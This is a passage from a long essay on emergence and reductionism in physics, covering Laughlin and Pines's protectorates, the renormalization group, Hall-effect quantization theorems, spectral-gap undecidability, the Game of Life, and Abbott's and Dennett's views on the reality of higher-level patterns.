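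Laughlin and Pines also say that a physicist locked in a room with the microscopic equations could not work out the rules of a protectorate without experiments. In his book, Laughlin proposes a similar test, which is to show that the microscopic rules are correct and then challenge very clever people to predict things with them. Their failure would only show the limits of what people can work out, because a law can follow from the equations before anyone derives it, as Kepler's laws followed from Newton's. Physicists also sometimes succeed. In 2006 Andrei Bernevig, Taylor Hughes and Shou-Cheng Zhang, at Laughlin's university, predicted that certain thin layers of mercury telluride would conduct along their edges but not through the middle, and Laurens Molenkamp's group observed this the following year. Physics World's *Engaging view of emergence*, a review of Laughlin's book, had good reason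 to question his statement that all important laws are "serendipitous discoveries, not deductions".

The paper is less absolute than its best-known sentence. Laughlin and Pines allow that the logical path back to the microscopic equations can be discerned for some protectorates. The path is easy to follow for the crystal, their simplest protectorate. For others, such as superfluid helium-3 and the cuprate superconductors, they say that no trace of it remains.

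### Deriving the law of sound

Take a long row of equal masses m, a distance a apart, with a spring of stiffness K between each mass and the next. Let uₙ be the distance that mass number n has moved from its resting place. The two springs attached to it pull it towards its neighbours, so Newton's second law gives

m × (acceleration of mass n) = K(uₙ₊₁ + uₙ₋₁ − 2uₙ).

Now suppose that a wave runs along the row, uₙ = A cos(kna − ωt), where k is 2π divided by the wavelength and ω is 2π times the frequency. For such a wave, uₙ₊₁ + uₙ₋₁ equals 2uₙ cos(ka), and the acceleration is −ω²uₙ. Substituting these gives mω² = 2K(1 − cos ka) = 4K sin²(ka/2), and therefore

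ω = 2√(K/m) |sin(ka/2)|.

If the wavelength is much longer than the spacing, ka is small and sin(ka/2) is nearly ka/2. The formula becomes ω = a√(K/m) × k, so all long waves travel at the same speed, a√(K/m). This ordinary law of sound follows from the motion of the individual masses.

The same derivation shows that the law does not depend on every microscopic detail. Doubling both m and K leaves the speed unchanged, so measuring the speed does not determine either one. Adding weaker springs between second neighbours changes the speed of long waves, but it is still the same for all of them. The law is accurate only when the wavelength is much longer than the spacing. At ka = 0.1, where the wavelength is about 63 spacings, the constant-speed law is wrong by 0.04 per cent. At ka = π, the shortest possible wave, neighbouring masses move in opposite directions and the true frequency is 64 per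 cent of the predicted one. An audible note in steel has a wavelength of metres, so the error from this source is less than one part in 10¹⁹.

Laughlin and Pines would say that sound exists because of an organizing principle, the broken symmetry of the crystal. The derivation is consistent with this, but it shows that the principle comes from the microscopic equation. The forces depend only on the distances between the masses, so shifting the entire row takes no energy, and a very long wave is almost the same as such a shift. If an extra spring ties each mass to its own spot, shifting the row does take energy. Even the longest waves then have a frequency well above zero, and ordinary sound disappears.

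Quantum mechanics adds little. Each wave behaves as a separate oscillator whose energy rises in steps of hω/2π, and one step is one phonon. Laughlin and Pines's catastrophe of dimension does not arise, because the waves pass through one another, so one can solve for each separately.

But the derivation starts from springs, and the "Theory of Everything" equation in Laughlin and Pines's paper contains electrons and nuclei, not springs. Calculating K for a real solid from the behaviour of its electrons requires approximations, and proving from first principles that the atoms form a crystal is a very hard mathematical problem. The chain shows that a law can be both derivable and insensitive to detail, but it does not by itself connect the law of sound to Laughlin and Pines's equation.

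### How the renormalization group explains insensitivity to detail

For systems harder to analyze than a row of springs, physicists use the *renormalization group*, a method for calculating how the description of a system changes with the scale of observation. Leo Kadanoff, Kenneth Wilson and others developed it in the 1960s and 1970s.

Imagine a row of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, with neighbours preferring to point the same way. Let J be the strength of this preference divided by the temperature (in suitable units). Now leave out every second magnet by averaging over both of its possible directions. The magnets that remain still influence one another, and a short calculation shows that they do so exactly as before but with a new strength J′, where

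tanh J′ = (tanh J)².

We can then treat the thinned-out row as a new row and repeat the step. Starting from J = 1, the strength falls to 0.66, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. Starting from J = 2 takes more steps, but the strength still shrinks towards zero. Seen from far enough away, the row looks like a collection of magnets that don't affect one another, whatever its original strength.

In two or three dimensions, averaging produces new kinds of interaction, so one needs a list of strengths instead of a single number. Butterfield (2014), in *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization*, describes the list as a point in a space of possible theories. Each round of averaging moves the point, and this repeated movement is called a flow. Some strengths grow along the flow and others shrink. Butterfield's rule is that an interaction whose initial strength has the dimensions of length to the power D fades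 roughly as (L/d)⁻ᴰ, where L is the scale of observation and d is the smallest scale in the theory. If D is 2, the interaction is a million times weaker at a scale a thousand times larger, so it still exists but has very little effect on large-scale measurements.

Many different starting points can flow to the same *fixed point*, where further averaging changes nothing. Physicists call the resulting similarity *universality*. Near T_c, the temperature at which the difference between water and steam disappears, the difference in their densities shrinks as |T − T_c|ᵖ. The magnetization of iron disappears in much the same way at its own critical temperature. Butterfield gives p as about 0.35 for such systems, while mean-field theory, an older approximation, predicted 0.5. More exactly, p is close to 0.33 for fluids and somewhat higher for iron, which has a different fixed point because magnetization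 can point in any direction while density can only go up or down. The critical temperatures also depend on the substance. Butterfield therefore thinks "commonality" would be a better word than "universality", and identifies the phenomenon with what philosophers call *multiple realizability*.

Laughlin and Pines appeal to the renormalization group too. They argue that the low-energy behaviour of matter becomes less and less sensitive to microscopic detail until all evidence of the microscopic equations is gone. They extend this argument to the vacuum, saying that if the universe is near the right kind of phase transition, low-energy experiments may never reveal what lies underneath.

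This argument concerns inference from large scales to small ones. If many microscopic theories flow to the same low-energy theory, an experimenter working at low energies cannot tell which of them is correct. Derivability concerns inference in the other direction. Each of those microscopic theories still flows to the low-energy theory, so a theorist who starts from one of them can follow the same flow to deduce the low-energy theory.

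Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, questions even this asymmetry. She argues that in quantum field theory the flow is reversible except at fixed points, so the mathematics treats large and small scales rather evenly. This makes technically possible a theory in which large-scale facts do not supervene on small-scale ones. She offers this as some reason to question reductionism, not as a refutation.

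### Whether this is more than reduction

Robert Batterman, a philosopher of physics, holds that the renormalization group explains protectorates in a way that ordinary reduction cannot. In *Emergence, Singularities, and Symmetry Breaking* (2009), he argues that mathematical singularities, points where a quantity jumps or becomes infinite, are crucial to understanding at least some emergent features. The standard theory treats boiling and freezing as singularities, which is puzzling because real substances contain a finite number of particles. Statistical mechanics calculates a substance's properties by adding up one smooth term for each arrangement of its particles, and a finite sum of smooth terms is smooth. The theory therefore gives a perfectly sharp transition only when there are infinitely many particles.

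In *Less is Different*, Butterfield (2011) replies that emergence and reduction are compatible. He defines reduction as deducing one theory from another with the help of definitions that link their vocabularies, an account that goes back to the philosopher Ernest Nagel. He defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust compared with that of the parts, or of smaller systems. The two seem to conflict because a valid deduction adds no content to its premises. Butterfield answers that one first lets some quantity, such as the number of particles, go to infinity and then performs the deduction, and that the novelty appears in that limit.

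One of his examples, analysed by the mathematician Henri Poincaré, is a roulette wheel divided into equal arcs, alternately red and black. As the arcs become narrower and more numerous, the chance of red approaches one half, for any croupier whose chances of stopping the wheel at different positions vary smoothly. The even odds are robust, because they don't depend on the croupier's habits, and one can prove that they must arise. They are exact only in the limit of infinitely many arcs, but a few dozen arcs make the odds nearly even. Butterfield says the same of a kettle. Perfect sharpness is an idealization, and the physically real behaviour is the weaker version found in a large finite system, a change too abrupt for any thermometer to distinguish from a jump. The chain of springs also fits this pattern, because its constant-speed law is exact only for infinitely long waves but is very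 good for waves 63 spacings long.

Batterman later made his claim more precise. According to *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021), he holds that explaining real, finite systems requires mathematical infinities but does not require any real system to be infinite. The same work disputes even this, and sketches how to find the fixed points without relying on singularities. In *Emergence and singular limits*, Wayne (2012) argues that the lower-level description completely explains the behaviour of a simple electrical oscillator, even though the oscillator's equations have a singular limit. Butterfield also notes that Batterman has softened his position, now accepting that Nagel's account probably works where the limit is not singular and no longer seeing singularities as a real obstacle to some general relation between the theories.

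Limits are an ordinary part of mathematics, so needing one does not show that a deduction has failed. Batterman's argument about explanation is stronger. A complete microscopic derivation of how iron loses its magnetism would not mention nickel, so it would not explain why the two lose it in the same way. Comparing many theories and finding what they share does explain it. Butterfield accepts this and describes the result as a unified family of reductions. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call such a family "reduction". *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) takes Butterfield's work to show that emergence and reduction can each occur with or without the other.

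Morrison makes a different argument, based on superconductors. Textbooks derive superconductivity from approximate models, yet some of its properties are exact. Morrison takes these exact results from Weinberg, a defender of reductionism, and points out that they follow from a symmetry principle that all the models share, the breaking of electromagnetic gauge invariance. A model of the electrons is needed to explain how the symmetry breaks and at what temperature, but not to derive the exact results. She concludes that changes in the microscopic theory would not affect the exact behaviour, and that one cannot really derive the principles from microscopic equations.

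The first half of this argument is right and important, but the second half does not follow from it. If each of several models implies a result, the result does not depend on which model is true, but it still follows from each of them. The details also matter more than the argument suggests. In *Emergent Physics and Micro-Ontology*, Morrison argues that deriving infinite conductivity does not require electrons to pair up, but the 2 in the flux quantum h/2e comes from that pairing. Leggett objects to the organizing principle itself, the spontaneous breaking of gauge symmetry. He calls it a myth and derives the same effects from the assumption that a very large number of electron pairs occupy one quantum state. Since both accounts give the same predictions, it is hard to insist that one of them is the true source of the law.

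Leggett does not side with Weinberg here, though. He grants that pure deduction from microscopic principles does not yield the behaviour of any interesting macroscopic system. Physicists often write down an *effective theory* (a theory accurate within a range of scales) from symmetry, plausible guesses and experiment, without deriving it from anything deeper. Butterfield shows that such a derivation is possible for whole classes of theories, but not that anyone has carried one out for a particular metal.

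### Theorems about the Hall effect

Laughlin himself supplied one of the best deductions in the subject. His 1981 argument, the one that counts electrons crossing the sample, explains why a whole number appears in the integer Hall effect. Bend the sheet of electrons into a loop, so that the current I runs around it and the voltage V is between its two edges. Now slowly increase the magnetic flux through the hole of the loop. The current equals the change in the electrons' energy divided by the change in flux. Once the flux has risen by h/e, gauge invariance makes the equations the same again. If electrons that can cross the sheet have no states available at nearby energies, the only thing that can have changed is that some whole number n of electrons has moved from one edge to the other. Moving them takes an energy neV, so

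I = neV ÷ (h/e) = n(e²/h)V.

The resistance V/I is therefore h/(ne²). Nothing in the argument requires solving the equations for the electrons, or knowing where the impurities are.

The argument has gaps as a proof, particularly when the electrons repel one another strongly. Matthew Hastings and Spyridon Michalakis filled many of them in a 2015 paper, *Quantization of Hall Conductance for Interacting Electrons on a Torus*. They consider electrons on a grid of L × L points whose opposite edges join up. They assume that the electrons interact only over short distances, that charge is conserved, that there is a single ground state, and that the energy gap above it (the *spectral gap*) stays open however large the grid is. From this they prove that the Hall conductance (the inverse of the Hall resistance) is a whole number times e²/h, with an error that shrinks faster than any power of 1/L. Sven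 Bachmann, Alex Bols, Wojciech De Roeck and Martin Fraas later extended the result to systems with several ground states. With three ground states, for instance, the conductance can be a multiple of one third of e²/h, as in the fractional effect.

These results refute the argument from precision because they show that one can deduce an exact value from a broad class of microscopic equations without solving them exactly. The proof also explains why the value is insensitive to detail. If two sets of equations satisfy the assumptions, and one can be gradually changed into the other without closing the gap, both must give the same whole number.

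A narrower form of the "no link" claim survives. The theorem applies if there is a gap, and someone still has to show that the electrons in a particular chip have one. Real electrons also repel one another over long distances, and real chips contain impurities. On a plateau, the impurities fill the gap with localized states, so exciting the system takes almost no energy and the theorem's main assumption fails. In the 1990s Jean Bellissard and colleagues proved exact quantization for samples with impurities, but their proof assumes that electrons do not repel one another. Laughlin and Pines say that the Hall effect is exact "because of localization", as though localization were an alternative to the microscopic equations. But Anderson discovered localization in 1958 by studying a microscopic model of particles moving among random obstacles, and mathematicians later proved that it occurs in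 such models.

### Properties that no general method can determine

In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no general method can determine whether a quantum system has a spectral gap. They studied square grids of particles in which each particle interacts only with its neighbours, by the same rule everywhere. They showed how to choose the rule so that the ground state encodes the entire history of a computer program, and so that the infinite grid has a gap or not depending on whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it stops, so no method can decide, for every grid, whether it has a gap. For any consistent system of mathematical axioms, there are also particular grids for which one can neither prove nor disprove from those axioms that a gap exists.

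Mile Gu, Christian Weedbrook, Álvaro Perales and Michael Nielsen had reached a similar conclusion in 2009 in *More Really Is Different*, a title that alludes to Anderson's. They used a regular grid of magnets that point up or down. With suitable interactions, successive rows of the ground state represent successive steps of a simple computer. Large-scale properties of the grid, such as its overall magnetization, then depend on what the computer does in the long run. In general, these properties are undecidable, even with complete knowledge of the microscopic interactions.

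These are the only results in this debate that prove underivability, so they come closest to supporting the strong form of "no link". But they are far from enough to establish Laughlin and Pines's thesis. The interactions are contrived, and in Cubitt and colleagues' construction each particle has an enormous number of possible states. Nobody has suggested that the Hall effect or superconductivity is undecidable in this way. The microscopic rule also still determines whether there is a gap, so supervenience holds even when the gap's existence can't be proved or disproved.

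Both results also concern infinite systems. For any finite grid, a computer could in principle calculate the gap. Reductionists have reason to hesitate before dismissing undecidability on this ground, because they also use infinite systems when they deduce sharp phase transitions. Butterfield's test, which is to look for what remains at finite size, is fairer, and the results do have a consequence for finite grids. If there were a formula for how large a grid must be before its eventual behaviour appears, one could calculate up to that size and settle the question. Since no method settles it, no such formula exists. A grid might look gapless at every size that anyone could simulate and then turn out to have a gap. In such a system, one could understand the parts and moderately large wholes and still be unable to predict how larger wholes behave, which is close to what Anderson meant by rejecting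 the constructionist hypothesis.

### Calculations from the Hamiltonian

A derivation can be a computer calculation as well as a proof. The calculation starts from the *Hamiltonian*, the expression for a system's total energy, and tests whether the emergent state follows. Laughlin guessed the wavefunction of the ν = 1/3 state in 1983. Within a few years, Duncan Haldane and Edward Rezayi had solved the equations numerically for a handful of electrons and found almost exactly the state Laughlin had guessed. Haldane also showed that the guess is exactly right for a certain short-range repulsion. Proving that this idealized system has a gap is harder, and in 2021 Bruno Nachtergaele, Simone Warzel and Amanda Young proved one for a simplified version.

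Neural networks have since made Weinberg's "algorithm" much more practical. In 2024 Yi Teng, David Dai and Liang Fu used a network to represent the wavefunction of electrons confined to a disk in a magnetic field. Following the variational principle, they adjusted the network until the energy was as low as possible. The network learned a rule for calculating the wavefunction's value for any arrangement of the electrons, so it did not have to store every value. It found the fractional Hall liquid without having Laughlin's formula built in, and it reached a lower energy than the usual numerical method, which considers only the lowest Landau level. When the researchers made the repulsion between electrons strong enough relative to the spacing of the Landau levels, the liquid changed into a crystal of electrons.

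Such calculations involve few electrons, and the researchers knew what they were looking for, so a sceptic could say that the calculations confirm a discovery but do not replace it. That objection is weaker for fractional Hall states without a magnetic field. In 2011 several groups found these states by solving simple models on a computer, twelve years before Park, Xu and colleagues measured one in molybdenum ditelluride. The theorists already knew about fractional states from experiments, but they worked out from the equations that such states could occur without a magnetic field.

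The evidence from superconductors is mixed. Laughlin and Pines wrote that approximate methods are least reliable for unprecedented behaviour. Yet in 2014 Defang Duan, Tian Cui and colleagues calculated that a compound of hydrogen and sulphur would superconduct at around 200 kelvin under very high pressure. The record for a conventional superconductor was then 39 kelvin. The next year Mikhail Eremets's group measured superconductivity in such a compound at 203 kelvin.

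The cuprates are harder, because their electrons repel one another so strongly that the usual approximations break down. Laughlin and Pines thought that deduction "probably cannot explain as a matter of principle" how these materials behave. Much of the work since then has used the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop around a square grid and the energy rises when two of them share a site. In 2024 Hao Xu, Shiwei Zhang and colleagues reported simulations in which this model, with hopping between diagonal neighbours included, superconducts both when it has extra electrons and when some are missing, as cuprates do. In 2025 Zhi-Hao Cui, Garnet Chan and colleagues published calculations that started from the actual atoms of several cuprates and reproduced the known trends in how the strength of pairing changes with pressure and with the number of copper-oxide layers. Neither group calculated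 the temperature at which a real cuprate starts to superconduct, and physicists still argue about what causes the pairing. But these results make it harder to maintain that deduction fails "as a matter of principle".

### Newton's laws

Laughlin's boldest example of a law that has not been derived from the microscopic equations is classical mechanics. In passages of *A Different Universe* that the blog post *Emergent Ideas* (2006) reproduces, he says that Newton's laws result from quantum matter gathering into large solids and fluids. He criticizes colleagues who call these laws an approximation to quantum mechanics for large systems, because "no legitimate approximation scheme has ever been found". He thinks the *correspondence principle*, which says that quantum mechanics must turn into Newtonian mechanics at large scales, is mathematically unprovable.

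He is right about one version of the principle. *The correspondence principle revisited* (Liboff 1984) shows that quantum mechanics does not always become classical as the quantum numbers, which label a system's energy levels, go to infinity, though textbooks often say it does. A particle in a cubical box and a rigid rotating body are both counterexamples, and letting the quantum numbers grow is not always equivalent to letting Planck's constant shrink.

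Another derivation starts from Paul Ehrenfest's 1927 result that, in quantum mechanics, a particle's average position accelerates according to the average force on it. This is approximately Newton's second law when the force hardly varies across the particle's wavefunction, so the approximation is good for as long as the wavefunction stays narrow. A heavier object's wavefunction spreads more slowly, whether or not the object is solid. If a free electron starts with a wavefunction one nanometre wide, the width doubles in about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. For a one-gram ball starting with the same width, doubling takes about a million years. Even a single proton in an accelerator follows a classical path to good accuracy without belonging to any solid or fluid, which is difficult to reconcile with Laughlin's account of where Newton's laws come from.

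The approximation is weak for chaotic motion, where the wavefunction spreads much faster. Wojciech Zurek has estimated that Saturn's tumbling moon Hyperion would stop behaving classically within about twenty years if nothing disturbed it. Sunlight and dust do disturb it, and constant interaction with the surroundings (*decoherence*) suppresses the quantum effects. Landsman's *Between classical and quantum* (2005) surveys decoherence together with the limits of small Planck's constant and of many particles. He treats all three as mathematically serious routes from quantum to classical physics, but the classical world they yield is an approximate appearance, relative to certain states and measurable quantities. He adds that they do not quite solve the measurement problem, the puzzle of why a measurement has one definite result. Laughlin can fairly call the derivation incomplete, but he cannot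 say that no legitimate approximation exists.

Laughlin's case for the independence of higher-level laws would be stronger if Newton's laws, or the Hall effect, did not follow from anything deeper, but his case for equal reality does not need this. Abbott thinks only the fundamental forces do anything, yet he still counts higher-level things as real and their laws as autonomous. Weinberg's favourite example of an explanation supports Abbott's view that higher-level things are real. Nobody concluded that the planets had no orbits when Newton deduced Kepler's laws from gravity. Astronomers gained a reason to trust the laws and learned where they would fail, for instance when one planet pulls on another.

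## Artificial worlds whose rules are fully known

When someone challenges Laughlin with the physics of a real material, he can reply that nobody has finished deriving its behavior from the underlying laws. He can't give this reply about an artificial world with a few simple rules, because its inventor has written down every law of the bottom level and a computer can follow those laws exactly. The philosopher Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, counts this "exact and total knowledge" as an advantage of studying such worlds. If two people know all the rules and still disagree about whether a moving pattern is real, they disagree about what should count as real, since neither is missing any physics.

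The most famous of these worlds is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised and Martin Gardner popularized in a 1970 magazine column. *The "Life" cellular automaton* (1975), a computing memo, recommends it as "a simplified model of the world as a whole".

### Predicting a glider

Life takes place on an endless square grid. Each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. All the cells change together, one step at a time. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

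Three live cells in a horizontal row show how this works. The two end cells have one live neighbour each, so they die. The middle one has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below the middle each have three live neighbours, so they come alive. The row is now vertical. At the next step it becomes horizontal again, and it keeps alternating forever. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes, because each has three live neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two.

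The *glider* has five live cells: three in a row, one directly above the right-hand end, and one diagonally above and to the left of that. After four steps the same shape reappears one cell lower and one cell further right. *The Existence of Software* points out that the cells do not move, so the motion belongs to a higher-level object. Nothing in Life can spread faster than one cell per step, a limit enthusiasts call the speed of light. The glider travels at a quarter of that speed.

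A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after 4,000 steps it will be 1,000 cells further along the diagonal. One can get the same answer by applying the rules to a five-by-five window that moves with the glider and contains every cell that could be alive at the next step. This takes 25 updates per step, or 100,000 in all. For a prediction four million steps ahead, the window method takes a hundred million updates, while the other method still takes one division. The division is also a valid derivation from the rules, since anyone can check the first four steps by hand and the same cycle then repeats.

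An *eater* is a small stable pattern which, if it faces the right way, destroys an arriving glider and then recovers its own shape. If there is one 400 cells along the glider's path, the division gives the right answer for about the first 1,600 steps. After that it gives a position for a glider that no longer exists, while the cell-by-cell calculation remains correct as long as it includes the eater. A single live cell in the glider's path makes no difference, because it has no live neighbours and dies at the first step, long before the glider arrives. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* sorts the possible disturbances to a glider into those that destroy it and those that do not.

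Adding a rule about eaters can improve the higher-level theory. Enthusiasts have compiled libraries of patterns and their collisions, although Abbott notes that a slight change in how two patterns meet can produce a quite different outcome. Some patterns have no known shortcut for predicting their behavior. The R pentomino also has five live cells, but it grows into a changing mass of debris and throws off gliders. People learned by running the rules that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

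Bedau uses this contrast to define weak emergence more strictly than usual. He calls a property weakly emergent only if one can derive it from the microscopic facts by simulation but not by any shorter method, however fast the computer. By this standard, the point at which the R pentomino stops growing is emergent but the position of a glider crossing empty space is not, whereas Abbott would count both as emergent.

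### A computer made of gliders

Abbott holds that only the rules turn a cell on or off, but he uses Life to argue that a higher level can have its own laws. His main example is a *Turing machine*, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of instructions. With the right table, it can carry out any procedure that a computer can.

One can build such a machine out of Life patterns. A glider gun is a pattern that emits gliders at regular intervals. A stream of gliders can carry a message if a glider stands for 1 and a gap stands for 0. Two gliders that meet at right angles in the right way destroy each other. So if a message crosses a full stream from a gun, each glider in the message removes one from the stream, and each gap lets one through. The stream that comes out has gliders exactly where the message had gaps, which is the logical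 operation NOT. Other arrangements give AND and OR, and a large enough collection of these makes a computer. Conway proved that this could work, and Paul Rendell later built a complete Turing machine on the grid.

Abbott next argues that *computability theory*, the theory of these machines, does not come from Life. Its theorems are about machines, tapes and programs, while the rules of Life refer only to cells and neighbours. Turing proved his main theorem more than thirty years before Life existed. Someone who discovers that a Turing machine can run on a Life grid learns nothing new about what Turing machines can do.

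Yet the theory has consequences for the grid, because Turing's result about which programs stop applies here too, as it does to the spectral gap. Suppose a method could decide, for every starting pattern in Life, whether the grid eventually stays the same or repeats. To find out whether a program stops, one could build a Life computer that runs it and makes the grid settle when the program stops. (A program stuck in a loop would also make the grid repeat, so the computer needs a counter that grows for as long as the program runs.) The method would then solve Turing's problem, which is impossible, so no such method can exist for Life either.

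Abbott calls this kind of inference *downward entailment*. One proves a result about the abstraction without mentioning cells, then applies it to any cells that implement the abstraction. He offers it as a replacement for downward causation, the idea that a whole acts on its own parts. Turing's theorem does not change what any cell does. The rules alone determine the fate of each starting pattern, but no general method can predict the fate of every pattern.

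Abbott (2007), in *Reductionism, emergence, and levels of abstractions*, says people who insist on talking only about cells have a "blind spot". They can account for every cell at every step, but they cannot say that the machine is multiplying two numbers. In the 2006 paper he imagines anthropologists studying a tribe whose faces are grids of blinking lights. They discover the rules of Life and can explain every light on a teenage girl's face, but they miss that she has programmed herself to be a Turing machine.

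### Wheels, solids and Newton's laws

Abbott believes that nature implements abstractions in the same way. Abbott's *Abstractions and implementations* uses the example of a wheel rolling down a hill. If the wheel is round and rigid and does not slip, geometry gives the path of every atom in it. An atom on the rim travels eight times the wheel's radius on each turn, whether the wheel is steel or oak. If the wheel hits a rock and shatters, its atoms no longer implement a round object, and the geometry of wheels no longer gives their paths. Downward entailment works only while the implementation is intact, just as the division works only while the glider's path is clear.

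The 2006 paper applies this to Laughlin's two main examples, solids and Newton's laws. Newton's laws, like the lattice theory of ice, hold only within a limited range. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by about five parts in a billion. At a tenth of the speed of light the error is half a per cent, and at nine tenths the formula gives less than half the true momentum. Abbott says such limits are the conditions under which nature can implement an abstraction, and they don't make it less important.

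He also suggests that phase transitions occur where the ranges of two incompatible abstractions meet. This fits ice and water well but Newton's laws badly. Abbott reasons that if Laughlin is right that these laws do not approximate quantum mechanics, there should be a phase transition on the way down to the quantum scale, and he gives the example of helium turning into a superfluid. But that is a collective change in many atoms. A single free particle has no such boundary, because its wavefunction spreads at a rate that varies smoothly with its mass. Some abstractions therefore become gradually less accurate instead of ceasing to apply at a definite point.

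In Laughlin's protectorates, properties such as the Hall resistance stay the same under many changes to the microscopic equations, but even a small change to the rules of Life can destroy its gliders. Bedau describes a version in which a live cell needs exactly three live neighbours to survive, instead of two or three. Under this rule, a random starting pattern that develops richly in Life quickly shrinks to a few small remnants. A glider breaks up at the first step, because one of its cells needs to survive with only two live neighbours. If both birth and survival require exactly two live neighbours, almost any starting pattern grows into spreading chaos. Life can therefore show that a higher level has useful laws, but it does not illustrate Laughlin's point that those laws are insensitive to the details of the level below.

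### Whether the rules entail the higher-level laws

A reductionist can reply that Abbott has left out the definitions. Once someone defines "glider", "tape" and "Turing machine" as arrangements of cells, the rules and the definitions together entail every fact about the machine on the grid. For example, deriving the glider's speed takes only a definition and four applications of the rules. Abbott's remark that Life "doesn't include the concept of a Turing machine" shows only that one has to add the concept. Nagel's account of reduction, which Butterfield uses, allows such definitions.

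Abbott answers in two notes to *Abstractions and implementations*. One example is a device made of a Life grid with a separate Turing machine attached. Every theorem of computability theory follows from a full description of this device, but the proofs never use the part about Life. Abbott calls the rules of Life "unused assumptions" and says the theory has no special connection to them. Similarly, Euclid's axioms and the laws of physics together entail the theorems of geometry, but only because the axioms alone entail them.

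Abbott is right that the theorems of computability theory do not depend on the rules of Life, but that is because they are pure mathematics and would be true even if nobody had ever built a Turing machine. Facts about what happens on the grid do depend on the rules. Under slightly different rules, it would be false that gliders move one cell every four steps, or that a certain pattern works as a computer. Laughlin's laws are like these facts, because they describe what crystals and electrons do. The independence of computability theory from Life therefore gives little support to the idea that the laws of solids are independent of quantum mechanics.

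Abbott thinks that he and Weinberg disagree less than it seems. At a workshop in 2012, someone asked Weinberg whether he only meant that higher-level laws must be compatible with lower-level ones. He answered, "No, I mean entailment." One of his examples was that the angles of any triangle of sticks or pencil marks on Earth add up to 180 degrees because gravity here is too weak to curve space much. Abbott takes him to mean that physics determines where Euclid's theorem applies, which is compatible with the theorem having its own proof. This reading is sensible for the triangle example but less convincing for Weinberg's other examples. Newton derived Kepler's laws from gravity, and Boltzmann derived the laws of thermodynamics from the motion of molecules. Both derivations give the laws themselves, as well as the conditions under which they hold.

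### Dennett's real patterns

None of this explains why we should call a glider real but not a random scatter of cells. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a test. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was mainly interested in whether beliefs are real, but he started with a simpler case, a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, while describing the bars takes far fewer.

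If random errors flip some of the dots between black and white, an exact description must list the errors as well as describe the bars. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, an efficient code needs about 73 bits for the errors. If a quarter are wrong, it needs about 730, which is still fewer than the 900 bits needed to list every dot. If each dot has an even chance of being wrong, the errors alone take the full 900 bits, and describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if there is a more efficient description of the data than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". By this standard, a pattern that people miss, but that creatures with different eyes might notice, is still real.

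He calls his position "mild realism" and places it between Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are structures in the brain and Richard Rorty's view that the pattern exists only for the observer.

The test needs some care when applied to Life. A cell-by-cell film of a glider crossing a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells takes about four billion bits, but the rules and the starting pattern already describe the whole film in a few lines. Although introducing the word "glider" does not shorten that description, it saves computation because one division replaces 100,000 updates.

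James Ladyman and Don Ross account for this kind of saving in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go* by comparing descriptions by *logical depth*, roughly the number of steps a computer needs to produce the data from its shortest description. They also make the test stricter. A real pattern must be *projectible*, meaning that it supports predictions about cases nobody has yet observed, and it must capture something that no pattern requiring less computation already captures. A glider passes because it lets one predict which cells will be alive in the distant future with very little computation. A category of "gliders and nearby blocks" fails if the separate ideas of a glider and a block already give all the same predictions with less computation. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman describes a real pattern more simply as something indispensable to the generalizations that predict and explain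 how the world behaves.

Ladyman nevertheless warns against using Life as a model of nature. Life has a bottom level by design, whereas he and Ross doubt that nature has one. The machinery that runs Life is in a computer, outside the grid. The only evidence for a glider is the arrangement of the cells, while scientists usually detect a real thing in several independent ways. The mathematician Henri Poincaré accepted atoms when very different experiments agreed on how many there are in a given amount of matter. An iron bar's rigidity has the same kind of support. It shows up in how the bar resists bending and in the speed of sound through it, and X-rays reveal the lattice that explains both. If Life makes higher-level things look a little insubstantial, that may be partly because Life is so much simpler than the world.

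Unlike all three philosophers, Abbott does not require a saving. He says that what matters is whether nature implements a higher-level phenomenon, not whether anyone would benefit from having beliefs about it, and he does not mind whether people call it "mildly real" or something else. In *The reductionist blind spot* (2009), he accordingly treats levels of abstraction as objective features of nature, and says that the important relation between them is "implements", not "is composed of". His 2007 paper comes closer to Dennett by arguing that levels are objectively real because they have lower entropy and so can be described compactly. He adds a physical sign, which is that a bound object has a different mass from its separate parts. A helium nucleus, for example, has about 0.75 per cent less mass than its separate protons and neutrons. But a glider has no mass, so a difference in mass cannot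 be what makes gliders real.

### Whether reality comes too cheaply

Abbott requires no saving, so his 2006 paper counts as emergent anything that can be computed from the state of a system, including the number of live cells in the prime-numbered columns of a Life grid. Dennett gives another example, the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but it has no scientific use. If it is as real as anything else, then calling rigidity equally real says little about rigidity. Abbott admits that his definition may be too broad and leaves the matter open.

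He could give a better answer. His claim about equal reality applies to abstractions that nature implements, and later in the same paper he defines an abstraction as the design of a mechanism that produces certain results. The theory of a lattice describes such a mechanism, but the prime-column count is not one, because the count at one step does not determine the count at the next. This definition excludes the socks, but his claim then depends on what it takes to implement a mechanism, and two philosophers have argued that it takes almost nothing.

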